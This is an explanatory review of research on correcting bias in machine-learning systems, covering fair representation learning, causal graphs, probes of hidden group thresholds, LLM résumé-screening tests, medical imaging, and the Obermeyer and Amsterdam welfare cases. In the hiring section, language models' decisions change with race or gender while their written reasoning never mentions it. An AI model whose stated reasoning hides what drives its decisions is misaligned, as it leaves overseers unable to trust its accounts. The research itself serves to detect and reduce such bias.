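In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested fair representation learning, an in-processing method for neural networks, on medical images with three kinds of planted bias. The network condenses each image into a set of numbers, called a representation, and predicts a disease from it. During training, a second network learns to predict the protected attribute from the representation, and the first learns to prevent this.

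The three biases correspond to different arrows in a causal graph:

- Prevalence: the disease is more common in one group's records than in the other's.
- Presentation: the disease looks different in one group, perhaps because doctors diagnose that group later.
- Annotation: doctors label the same condition differently in the two groups.

Jones and colleagues first prove that the method cannot improve accuracy if the test data have the same distribution as the training data. A properly trained ordinary network uses information about the group only if this improves its predictions, which means the training data are biased. Removing that information is harmless only if the information does not improve predictions on the test data, which means the test data are unbiased. The same distribution cannot meet both conditions. The method can still equalize approval rates, but with some loss of accuracy.

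They then trained 660 networks on chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina. For one group, they blurred half of the images that showed disease, deleted half, or relabelled half as healthy. They left the test images unaltered. Fair representation learning improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group only when the images were blurred and the protected attribute was easy to infer from them. It helped little when images were missing or relabelled. When the attribute was hard to infer, the method made predictions substantially worse for both groups, perhaps because the signs of group membership were hard to separate from the signs of disease. The original datasets, which the team treated as unbiased, may contain biases of their own.

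The next table matches planted causes with corrections. Its first column also gives the step at which the bias enters.

| Planted cause | What worked | What failed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling: one group's positive cases are missing | Equal opportunity, equalized odds, reweighting | Demographic parity, fair representation learning | Blum and Stangl; Jones and colleagues |
| Labels: random positive cases recorded as negative | Equal opportunity, reweighting | Equalized odds, fair representation learning | Blum and Stangl; Jones and colleagues |
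| Labels: borderline positive cases recorded as negative | Demographic parity, removing the protected attribute | Equal opportunity | Baumann and colleagues |
| Sampling and labels: both groups of positive and negative cases affected | Equal opportunity | Reweighting, equalized odds | Blum and Stangl |
| Features: understated for one group | Ordinary training that includes the protected attribute | Removing the protected attribute | Baumann and colleagues |
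| Features: blurred images for one group | Fair representation learning, if the group is easy to infer | Fair representation learning, if it is not | Jones and colleagues |
| Society and sampling: true rates differ and positive cases are missing | None tested | Equalized odds | Akpinar and colleagues |

To use this table, a developer would need to know, for example, whether staff misrecorded women's repayments at random or mainly in borderline cases, and the records do not show which.

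### Hidden common causes

The simulations so far plant a bias and test corrections that mostly ignore causes. Causal corrections can also fail if the graph they rely on omits a relevant factor. Suppose students of one race have grades that are 10 points lower on average. Race causes 6 points of the gap, and the other 4 come from a hidden factor, such as region, that is related to race but not caused by it. A developer who attributes the whole gap to race adds 10 points to these students' grades. If one of these students had been of the other race, the grade would have been 6 points higher before adjustment, but the student would not have received the extra 10 points. The adjusted grade would have been 4 points lower, and the prediction would have been lower too, so it is not counterfactually fair. LatentPre, which infers a hidden attribute from the data, would not solve this, because it assumes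 that the attribute is unrelated to race.

*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to estimate how much a hidden common cause could undermine counterfactual fairness. Its main example predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades and admission test scores. In the assumed graph, race influences both, and earlier grades influence test scores.

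1. Fit the graph on the assumption that there are no hidden causes. Calculate the part of each student's grades and test score that the graph leaves unexplained, and train a predictor on these leftovers alone.
2. Fit a second version of the graph in which the leftovers for grades and test scores are correlated, as they would be if a hidden factor affected both.
3. Use the second version to calculate what each student's grades and score would have been with a different race, and measure how much the predictions change.
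4. Search for the correlation, up to a chosen limit, that changes the predictions most.

The true correlation generally cannot be estimated from the data, so an expert has to judge which limit is plausible. In their experiments, Kilbertus and colleagues found that hidden causes weakened the guarantee. But even when these causes were strong, predictors designed for counterfactual fairness lost less fairness than ordinary ones, whether or not the ordinary ones used the protected attribute. An imperfect graph may still be better than none. However, the analysis covers only hidden causes and assumes that every arrow points the right way.

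### Different graphs from the same data

Developers often use algorithms to infer the arrows in a causal graph. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022), a framework for legal audits, reviews research in which different algorithms produced different graphs from the same dataset, and slight differences between graphs led to significantly different estimates of unfairness. Rahmattalabi and Xiang, citing work by Binkytė and colleagues on causal discovery for fairness, also say that small errors in a graph can significantly change these estimates.

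*Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) compares several algorithms against a benchmark graph, using data on heart failure patients. The PC algorithm, which Zhang and colleagues had used on the Adult data, found 7 of the benchmark's 27 links and added 4 false ones. The FCI algorithm, which can allow for hidden causes, linked the same pairs of variables as PC. The direct effect of the protected attribute was −6.9% in the benchmark graph and +3.2% in the FCI graph, but the change of sign means little because neither figure differs significantly from zero. The two graphs also shared only one intermediate variable, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat. This is more worrying, because a developer who repaired data along indirect paths would alter mostly different columns depending on the graph.

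### How one reversed arrow changes the repair

Some of this disagreement would remain even with unlimited data. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lender knows each applicant's religion, region and repayment record, and wants its decisions not to depend on religion.

| | Live in the north | Repay in the north | Live in the south | Repay in the south | Repay in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
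| 100 members of religion P | 80 | 72 | 20 | 12 | 84 |
| 100 members of religion Q | 40 | 36 | 60 | 36 | 72 |

Within each region, the two religions repay at the same rate, 90% in the north and 60% in the south. Two graphs fit these figures equally well:

- religion → region → repayment. People move to places where others share their religion.
- religion ← region → repayment. People grow up with the religion of their region.

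In the first graph, the 12-point gap is an indirect effect of religion. If region is inadmissible, fair data adaptation with P as the baseline would change the recorded region of 40 members of Q from south to north and change about 12 of their recorded defaults to repayments. In the second graph, the arrow between religion and region is reversed, so religion has no effect on anything and the whole gap is spurious. The same method would change no records, and a classifier could use region without violating counterfactual fairness.

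Statistical tests cannot distinguish between these graphs, because both imply that religion and repayment are unrelated within each region. The lender would have to find out whether people moved before or after adopting their religion. For sex, the direction of the arrow is usually obvious, as when Ghai and Mueller corrected the arrow between marital status and gender.

### What a partly known graph can guarantee

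A discovery algorithm can represent this kind of ambiguity by leaving some links without a direction. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, Zuo, Wei and colleagues (2022) consider every fully directed graph compatible with such a partial graph and sort the variables into three groups. The protected attribute influences definite descendants, directly or indirectly, in all of these graphs, possible descendants in some but not all, and definite non-descendants in none. In the lending example, region is a possible descendant of religion.

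A classifier that uses only definite non-descendants is counterfactually fair whichever graph is correct. These variables may be too few for accurate predictions, so Zuo and colleagues also offer a version that includes possible descendants. That version is more accurate but is not guaranteed to be counterfactually fair.

If the developer knows that nothing in the graph influences the protected attribute, every other variable is either definitely influenced by it or definitely not, even if some arrows still lack a direction. The developer can then achieve counterfactual fairness as if the whole graph were known. Assuming that nothing influences the attribute is reasonable for sex, but for religion it would select the first of the lender's two graphs, which might be wrong. One remedy is to treat the causes of a protected attribute as protected too, so the lender would also stop using region.

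The guarantee requires no hidden common causes and no selection bias. It also treats every effect of the protected attribute as unfair, so a developer who considers some paths admissible needs more detail. *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (2024) uses constrained optimization to address fairness defined by interventions.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Path-specific Causal Fair Prediction via Auxiliary Graph Structure Learning*, learn the graph and correct it at the same time. The user states only which attributes may carry the influence of the protected one. In their example, a retailer decides who receives a promotion, and race and gender may affect this decision only through customers' preferences. Training minimises a sum of four main parts:

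loss = prediction error + misfit to the data + penalty for loops + λ × strength of forbidden arrows

The method then reconstructs each record from the learned graph, starting with variables that have no causes, and predicts from the reconstructed values. On real data, it had a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than the methods it was compared with.

This procedure does not need a complete graph, but it introduces a new risk because the penalty favors graphs with weak forbidden arrows, whether or not those graphs are true. If race affects where customers live, the method might fit the data with a graph in which race affects preferences and preferences affect zip code. The influence of segregation would then appear to run through a permitted path.

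### Whether race and sex can be causes

Even a complete causal graph with no hidden causes assumes that race or sex is a single variable with separate effects. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann rejected this assumption in 2020. According to Rahmattalabi and Xiang's summary, they object that a causal graph shows a social category as an isolated point, when many complex features together make up the category. For example, if living under segregation is part of what it means to be Black in a particular society, an arrow from race to zip code does not connect a cause to a separate effect. Asking how a Black applicant would have fared as a white person in the same circumstances would then mean removing part of race while claiming to hold everything else fixed. Dividing the effects of race into direct and indirect ones would no longer have a clear meaning.

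Simulations cannot settle this dispute. Baumann and colleagues' generator makes the group a separate cause by construction, because it assigns each person's group with a weighted coin toss and then uses equations to add the group's effects.

Rahmattalabi and Xiang respond by proposing to study how a decision-maker perceives race or sex at a stated time. Researchers have changed these perceptions in experiments by sending employers similar résumés with different names. Such an experiment measures the effect of a particular signal. Changing an applicant's zip code instead of the name could give a different result, so an analyst has to specify the signal as well as the time. The approach also fits legal practice, since a discrimination case usually concerns what one employer did rather than everything that shaped an applicant's life.

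However, as with the college that selects by test score, an analyst who holds scores fixed will miss any discrimination that produced them. To detect bias in job interviews, the analyst has to set the moment of perception before the interview. And if every female applicant in the data has a doctorate and every male applicant has only a master's degree, nobody can separate the effect of perceived sex from that of education.

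This reply supports some data repairs better than others. A lender can ask whether loan officers would have decided differently if they had perceived an applicant's race differently, and DECAF can remove the corresponding arrow from race to the decision. Fair data adaptation depends on what a woman would have earned as a man, which involves her whole education and career. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right that such a question has no clear meaning, the method can still enforce demographic parity, but the claim that it removes the effect of sex would have no clear meaning either.

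## Tests for bias that remains inside a corrected model

Researchers can read and change a trained model's internal values, even if they never agree on a causal graph of society. They can also test whether a correction holds by trying the corrected model on new questions or new patients.

A common way to examine a network is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the protected attribute from the network's internal values. If the probe succeeds, the network contains information about the group, but its decisions may not depend on that information. Suppose the last layer of a lender's network produces two numbers for each applicant, one for income and one that is 1 for men and 0 for women. A probe would predict sex perfectly. Switching the second number changes nothing if the decision rule gives it a weight of zero, but it moves the score by two points if the weight is −2, as in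 the lending score whose effects cancelled out.

A probe alone cannot show that a correction has hidden a bias. Researchers also have to change the group information, inside the model or in its input, and check whether the decisions change.

### Group-specific thresholds inside a network

Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, ran both kinds of test on networks trained for demographic parity. The networks classified celebrity photographs by traits labelled in the dataset, such as smiling or attractiveness, with another labelled trait, such as gender or youth, as the protected attribute. The researchers applied the correction during training (in-processing) by penalizing the squared difference between the two groups' average outputs.

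For each of 72 pairs of a target and a protected attribute, researchers trained networks with 12 strengths of a penalty on unequal results, then fitted a probe to predict the protected attribute from the last layer. In 71 pairs, the probe tended to be more accurate when the penalty was stronger, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the target was attractiveness and the protected attribute was gender, the penalty raised the probe's accuracy by more than 8 points, to 98%.

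Group-specific thresholds are the most accurate way to meet a limit on the gap between groups, but a network that does not receive gender as an input has to infer it before it can apply them. To test whether the networks were doing this, Lohaus and colleagues compared them with a model built to infer gender and apply separate thresholds explicitly.

1. Train an ordinary network with two outputs that share the same last layer. One output, f, predicts attractiveness. The other, g, predicts gender and is close to 0 or 1.
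2. Combine them into a single score, F = f + a₁g + a₂, and give the favourable prediction when F is above zero. The threshold on f is then about −a₂ for one gender and −a₂ − a₁ for the other. Both outputs are weighted sums of the same internal values, so they merge into one output, and the finished network looks like any other.
3. Choose a₁ and a₂ so that F matches the decisions of a penalised network as closely as possible.
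4. Replace each person's g with the median value for the other gender, and count how many decisions change.

The match in the third step was about as close as the match between two penalised networks trained from different random starting points. In the fourth step, up to 30% of the decisions about attractiveness changed, compared with roughly 7% when the team retrained a network. The reconstruction also worked in reverse, as subtracting a multiple of g from a penalised network's score recovered the decisions of an uncorrected network about as well as retraining one would. The penalised networks had kept the old ranking of people and added an adjustment for gender.

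Massaging, a pre-processing method that changes labels, led to the same behaviour, with up to 35% of decisions depending on the inferred gender. So the finding applies to some data repairs as well as to in-processing.

This is good evidence that the penalised network uses gender, but it is indirect because the switch takes place in the reconstructed model, not in the network itself. Lohaus and colleagues accept that they cannot name an individual who was treated differently. The test was also inconclusive when the task was to predict smiling, where the penalty had reduced the gap only from 15 points to 10 and few decisions changed. Photographs also reveal gender unusually well, and a network that sees only a table of loan applications might not infer it as accurately.

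The networks here seem to have learned thresholds, which still undermines the idea that in-processing must do more than thresholding because it changes what a network learns. They were no more accurate as a result, and they were harder to control. When Lohaus and colleagues required an 80% reduction in the gap, the penalty achieved it for one of eight target traits, massaging for four, and the openly group-aware model for all eight. The researchers do not expect the finding to hold for the last layer of networks trained with fair representation learning, although earlier layers might still contain group information.

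Since 1991, US employment law has prohibited setting different cutoff scores by race, sex or religion on employment tests, even as a remedy for past inequality. Lohaus and colleagues argue that a network that implicitly sets such cutoffs is probably unlawful in many settings too, and they want the law changed to allow it. EU law is less restrictive.

### What word embeddings can and cannot show

The best-known claim that corrections hide bias concerns word embeddings, an older technology that represents each word as a list of numbers. Words used in similar contexts have similar lists. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues defined a word's gender bias as its position along the line from "she" to "he", and removed that component from every word that is not gendered by definition. In 2018, Jieyu Zhao and colleagues instead changed the training procedure so that most gender information ended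 up in a single number, which users could drop.

By that definition, both methods greatly reduced the bias. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined the words' positions relative to one another. They took the words with the strongest original bias, sorted 1,000 of them into two clusters without using gender labels, and separately trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict the original bias of 4,000 others.

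| | Removed after training: before | After | Changed training: ordinary version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the original bias | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correct predictions for new words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Random guessing would be right half the time. "Nurse" was no longer close to explicitly feminine words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The correction had moved all of these words in much the same way, so the distances between them hardly changed.

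Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the debiasing methods mostly hide bias. Their experiments show only that gender information remains in the embedding. They argue, plausibly, that a program for sorting résumés could learn to favour men from clusters of gender-stereotyped words, but they did not build one. Some of the clustering is also appropriate, because embeddings are meant to group related words. Nurses and caregivers do related work, so an embedding that separated them to conceal a stereotype would represent the words badly. The experiments do rule out the claim that removing one direction makes the embedding gender-neutral.

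### An internal edit that held up in realistic hiring tests

Large language models can screen job applications from written instructions, and the simplest way to correct bias is to add an instruction not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this correction with applications that were identical except for signals of race or gender, such as the name. Any consistent difference in interview rates must come from those signals, so the test detects whether the model uses them.

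In simple tests, the instructions almost eliminated the gaps. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as a company's name, location and culture, or a requirement to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared in both open models and commercial models current in mid-2025. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

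The gaps were hard to predict. When the prompt described Meta's culture and asked for a yes-or-no answer, three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gap, and adding the 10% rule brought it back. The written reasoning did not help detect the gaps. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which one model's decision changed with the demographic signal, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

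They then edited the open models from the inside. Using a separate set of artificial prompts, they averaged each model's activations (its internal values) for each of two groups, and rescaled the difference between the averages to obtain a direction u. At every layer and every position in the text, the edit replaces the activation v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u is the position of v along that direction and b is the midpoint between the groups. If the average position is 3 for men and 1 for women, everyone ends up at 2.

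The edit kept every gap below 2.5 points, and most below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in the alumni network of a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or of another college, such as Georgetown or Emory. This is a demanding test because the direction used in the edit came from more explicit signals in unrelated prompts. The edited models scored between 0.1 and 3.7 points lower on a standard test of general knowledge.

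This is the clearest case here of a correction after training that changed the decisions and kept working when conditions changed. Karvonen and Marks do not claim that it erases the concepts of race and gender from the model. A probe might still find them elsewhere in the activations, but that would not make the decisions less equal.

The edit could be made without knowing where the bias came from. Karvonen and Marks deleted the language about diversity from Meta's description, one possible source, but the gaps stayed at a similar size. The step in training that caused the models to favour some candidates remains unknown, and the edit has to be applied every time the model runs. The test also covers only the direct effect of a perceived signal of race or gender. The edit does not correct for a thinner résumé that results from poor schooling. The applications mostly lacked job descriptions,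 and the study compared only two races and two genders.

### Less information about race, more bias

Hidden group information is not always the problem. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found a case in which adding it helped. They compared Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, before and after alignment, the part of post-training that teaches a model to behave acceptably. They were not responding to a failed audit, but their work raises the same question about what a good score conceals.

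The explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement linking "black" to, for example, a revolver. The implicit prompts asked it to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". In the 70-billion-parameter version, alignment cut biased answers to the explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.13%. On the implicit prompts, the share of pairings that linked "black" with guilt, weapons or negative words rose from 64.1% to 91.4%; an unbiased model would score about 50%.

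Sun and colleagues propose that the aligned model takes "black" and "white" to mean colours, so it does not apply what it has learned about avoiding racial stereotypes. To test this, they inserted the activations for these words from the implicit prompts into a question asking whether a masked word referred to race or colour. In the aligned version of a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model, the answer shifted towards colour, while in the unaligned version it leaned slightly towards race.

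Inserting activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced the smaller model's implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. Further training on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" clearly referred to race reduced it to about 42%. When this training was confined to the early layers, biased answers to explicit prompts also fell, from 61.1% to 11.5%. But the model failed to give a definite answer in 3.7% of cases, up from 0.7%, and in about 17% when the training included later layers.

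These interventions show that how the model represents the words affects its answers. It is less certain that the answers amount to hidden racial bias. When the prompts used names associated with Black and white people, the aligned model linked the Black names with the negative words only 38.5% of the time, below the neutral 50%. When the prompts stated that "black" and "white" were colours, the figure was 93.6%, almost the same as with no explanation. This suggests that much of the measured bias is an association with the colour black. Sun and colleagues count an answer as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial, and readers may well read it that way. But the study does not show that the aligned model would treat a Black applicant worse.

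### Side effects on other groups

A correction can also reduce the bias it targets while making other biases worse. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested four corrections on ten language models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. In each of the 160 experiments, they applied one correction to one model, targeting one kind of stereotype (race, gender, religion or profession), and then measured all four kinds. The targeted score improved significantly in 20.6% of the experiments. Scores for the other three kinds became significantly worse in 31.5% of the measurements.

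"Worse" needs care here, because the score combines two things:

score = coherence × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

Coherence is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful sentence to an irrelevant one, and S is the percentage in which it prefers a stereotype to its opposite. A model with a coherence of 90 and an S of 60 scores 72. If a correction lowers S to 55 but also lowers coherence to 75, the score falls to 67.5, even though the model has become less stereotyped. Some of the reported harm is therefore damage to the model's command of language, and this damage was greatest in the smaller models.

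Two of the four methods remove a direction from the activations, much as Karvonen and Marks did. They reduced the stereotyping they targeted in only 35% and 42.5% of runs. Differences in the edits may partly explain the gap. Chand and colleagues erased the component completely in one late layer or in the last five, while Karvonen and Marks moved it to a midpoint in all layers because they had found that plain erasure badly damaged some models. The tests also differ, since Chand and colleagues measured preferences between sentences and Karvonen and Marks measured a decision about a candidate.

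Side effects are not inevitable either. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to forget stereotypes of all four kinds together. If the preference for one kind began to reverse, the procedure swapped the examples to forget with the ones to keep. For the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, S fell from 67.7 to 51.7 on the same benchmark, and coherence fell by 0.4 points. The model also scored close to 50 on a second benchmark that it had not trained on. Results on two benchmarks are better evidence than results on one, but both benchmarks test the model on sentences rather than on decisions about people.

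### Biases that date from early training

Liu and colleagues also found that changes learned on a base model still reduced bias when applied to a version of it later trained to follow instructions. They infer that the stereotypes enter during pretraining, when a model first learns from a very large body of text, and that later training does not remove them.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, looked for the same pattern in a different kind of bias, the habit of giving one answer when many would do. Asked for a random popular butterfly, one model answered "Monarch" every time. The researchers put each of 4,442 such questions to the model 30 times and then set it in 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Their depth score is

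depth = share of direct answers that agree × share of reworded answers that match

"Monarch" appeared in 93% of the situations, which gives a depth of 0.93. When asked for a random number, the model picked 42 in 73% of direct answers but 13% of reworded ones, which gives a depth of about 0.10. A bias counts as deep if more than 65% of the direct answers agree and the depth is above 0.40, and as shallow if only the first condition holds.

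The share of questions affected by deep biases rose only from 9.8% after pretraining to 12.6% at the end of training, while the share affected by shallow biases rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. The team then tried to remove both kinds from the model as it was just after instruction tuning.

| | Deep | Shallow |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| Improved instructions | 9.2% | 19.2% |
| Further training on varied answers | 6.3% | 14.7% |

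Further training removed similar shares of the deep and shallow biases, about 42% and 41%. Vo and colleagues conclude that deep biases are harder to remove because they fell by fewer percentage points, but there were fewer of them to begin with. Only the improved instructions did relatively worse on deep biases, removing 15% of them against 23% of the shallow ones. That fits the hiring tests, where instructions also failed once the context changed. Nobody has shown that the pattern extends from harmless biases, such as a preference for one butterfly, to social bias.

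If a model acquired a bias in pretraining, cleaning the data for a later training stage may not remove it. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, removed stereotypes from a text dataset and balanced its references to different groups. This made the data measurably less biased, but models trained further on it did not consistently improve on bias benchmarks. Görge and colleagues warn that any further training can shift these scores. A fair comparison therefore needs a second model trained further on the uncleaned text, which some earlier studies did not include.

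### Corrected models in new hospitals

In medicine, researchers can test a correction by trying the model on patients from a population it was not trained on. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) tested a network that identifies skin conditions from photographs. Its accuracy differed by at most 1.05 points between age groups on patients from the American clinics that supplied its training data, but by 12.86 points on patients in Colombia.

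To find out why, they added a variable for the site to a causal graph of age, sex, skin condition and image. An arrow from the site to a variable means the variable's distribution differs between the two sites even when its direct causes are the same. To test for an arrow into skin condition, for example, they reweighted the patients so that age and sex matched across sites and then compared how common each condition was. They found arrows into the patients' demographics, the conditions and the images. Equalized odds is certain to carry over only if inputs from patients of the same group with the same condition have the same distribution at both sites, and here they did not.

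In their other case, the researchers corrected a model that used hospital records to predict which intensive care patients would stay more than three days. They trained it on general units at a Boston hospital and applied post-processing for equalized odds across age groups. In the general units, the violation of equalized odds fell almost to zero, and the accuracy gap fell from 7 points to 0.8. In the same hospital's cardiac units, the correction raised the violation from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap from about 7 points to 11.4.

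A correction that balances one effect against another can also fail because the balance depends on the population, so this failure does not show that the model had a hidden dependence on age. The lending score that subtracts two points from men has no average gap between men and women when men's incomes are one unit higher on average. In a region where they are only half a unit higher, the same score puts women one point ahead on average. Schrouff and colleagues note that a correction made at one site provably transfers only in special cases, mainly when only the mix of groups changes.

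The largest of these studies links how well fairness transfers to new datasets with the information inside the model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, using six training methods, and tested them on five other datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Probes could predict patients' age, sex and race from the networks' last internal layer. Yang and colleagues note that a network need not use this information, but networks that contained more of it tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was to recognise a healthy X-ray. This suggests that the information contributes to the gaps, though something else about the networks could produce both.

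Several corrections closed the gaps on Boston data with little loss of overall performance, but whether they helped elsewhere depended on the diagnosis and the patient groups compared. In detecting fluid around the lungs, networks that were fairer across age groups in Boston were almost always fairer on the other data too (a correlation of 0.98). In detecting collapsed lungs, networks that were fairer in Boston across groups defined by both sex and race tended to be less fair on the other data (−0.50). The correlation was negative in 5 of the 16 pairings of diagnosis and patient grouping, and weakly positive in 3 more.

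For a developer who has only local data, the network with the smallest local gap may not be the best choice. Across 42 external tests, Yang and colleagues got smaller gaps on average by choosing the network from which a probe could learn least about the patient's group. A form of fair representation learning was the best training method on average. Their significance tests compare averages from repeated resampling of the same 42 settings, so the very small p-values they report overstate the certainty of this result. Jones and colleagues found that fair representation learning rarely improves accuracy for the disadvantaged group, but the two findings are compatible because a gap can also shrink when the better-served group loses accuracy.

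If the pattern holds, group information that is merely present in a network is still a warning sign, because the network may come to depend on it in ways that work at one hospital but fail at another. The pattern would also be a reason against parity penalties like those Lohaus and colleagues studied, which increased that information. Neither team tested this combination.

The problem persists in newer and larger models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a leading general-purpose model for chest X-rays on five international datasets. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and the gaps were larger than those of board-certified radiologists. It also contained far more information about patients' race than radiologists could see in the images. Without an intervention, these findings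 do not establish that the model misses disease because of what it has inferred about race.

Tests on another hospital's stored records cover only past cases. The review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (2026) points out that a model can perform equitably on such cases and behave differently once clinicians start using it, because patient populations drift over time.

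## Corrections made to systems in use

Companies and public bodies have also corrected systems that affect patients, welfare applicants, crime suspects and people looking for a home. Four cases are documented well enough to compare the likely cause of the bias with what the organisation changed and what happened next.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run programmes that offer extra nursing and medical attention to patients with complex needs, and use software to choose the patients. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan examined one such widely used commercial algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). It calculated a risk score from each patient's insurance data and did not use race. At the hospital they studied, patients with scores in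 the top 3% were automatically identified for the programme.

Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. Black patients at the cut-off had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. If the hospital had replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off, the Black share of those selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

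Obermeyer and colleagues traced the problem to the label, which was future health-care costs. The makers had chosen it on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more. But Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they faced more barriers to care. The algorithm was close to unbiased as a forecast of cost. Black and white patients with equal scores went on to cost about the same, so an audit that took the recorded label as correct would have found little wrong.

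The researchers then changed only the label. On the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14% of the top 3% when the model was trained to predict cost, and 27% when it was trained to predict the number of active chronic conditions.

The figure of 84% comes from a second test, which they ran with the algorithm's maker on its national data for about 3.7 million patients. With the original label, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. With a label that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell to 7,758. The reduction is

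(48,772 − 7,758) / 48,772 = 0.84

This is strong evidence that the choice of label produced most of the measured bias, because nothing else changed. But the test makes the new label look somewhat better than it is. The test counted chronic conditions, and the new label was partly a prediction of health, so the model had learned to predict something close to what the test measured. Recorded conditions also depend on diagnosis, so if Black patients see doctors less often, both the label and the test miss some of their illnesses.

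The 84% also comes from a test on stored data. The researchers and the maker planned to include the improvement in a later version, but the paper does not report how many more Black patients entered a programme or whether their health improved. Changing the label did not remove the barriers that had kept spending on Black patients lower, although extra care for more of them might reduce those barriers a little.

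### Amsterdam's welfare screening model

Amsterdam tried to correct a bias by reweighting its training data, and then tested the retrained model on new applicants. The city had built the model, called Smart Check, to decide which welfare applications staff should investigate for errors, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 features, none of which was gender, nationality or ethnic background, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. An investigator could then ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home.

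The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The next table shows how the first model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under four definitions of fairness.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
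| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the last. The city chose the second measure, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be needlessly investigated, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one.

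The city responded with a form of reweighing, which gave more weight to Western applicants labelled as worth investigating and to non-Western applicants labelled as not worth investigating. After retraining, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. The city did not try to correct other biases. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and the difference grew.

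In the summer of 2023, the city used the retrained model on all incoming applications, this time with real investigations. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations without making each one much more likely to find a problem. In late November 2023, the city announced that it was shelving the project. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, has April to July.)

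One possible explanation for the extra investigations is the training data. The data came from past investigations, so more than half of the records were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. Lighthouse Reports suggests that this left the threshold too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold.

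The change in the mix of cases does not easily explain why the bias reversed. The rates in the table imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants in those data were blameless, meaning they needed no investigation, compared with 40% of the non-Dutch ones. To wrongly flag, say, 14% of all applicants in each group, a model would have to flag 26% of the blameless Dutch applicants and 35% of the blameless non-Dutch ones. If that model were then applied to a population in which 93% of each group was blameless, it would wrongly flag about 25% of all Dutch applicants and 32% of all non-Dutch ones. If error rates among blameless people had stayed the same, the pilot should therefore have wrongly flagged a larger share of non-Dutch applicants, but the opposite happened.

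The labels are a more plausible cause. The city admitted that what counted as worth investigating was open to interpretation, and reweighting could not correct a caseworker's judgment about whom to suspect. The pilot's results also resemble those of the old manual process, in which women were more likely than men to be wrongly investigated and non-Dutch applicants seem to have been less likely than Dutch ones. Perhaps the model reproduced the caseworkers' habits. But the first model had learned from the same labels and was biased against non-Dutch applicants, so those habits cannot fully explain the pilot's results.

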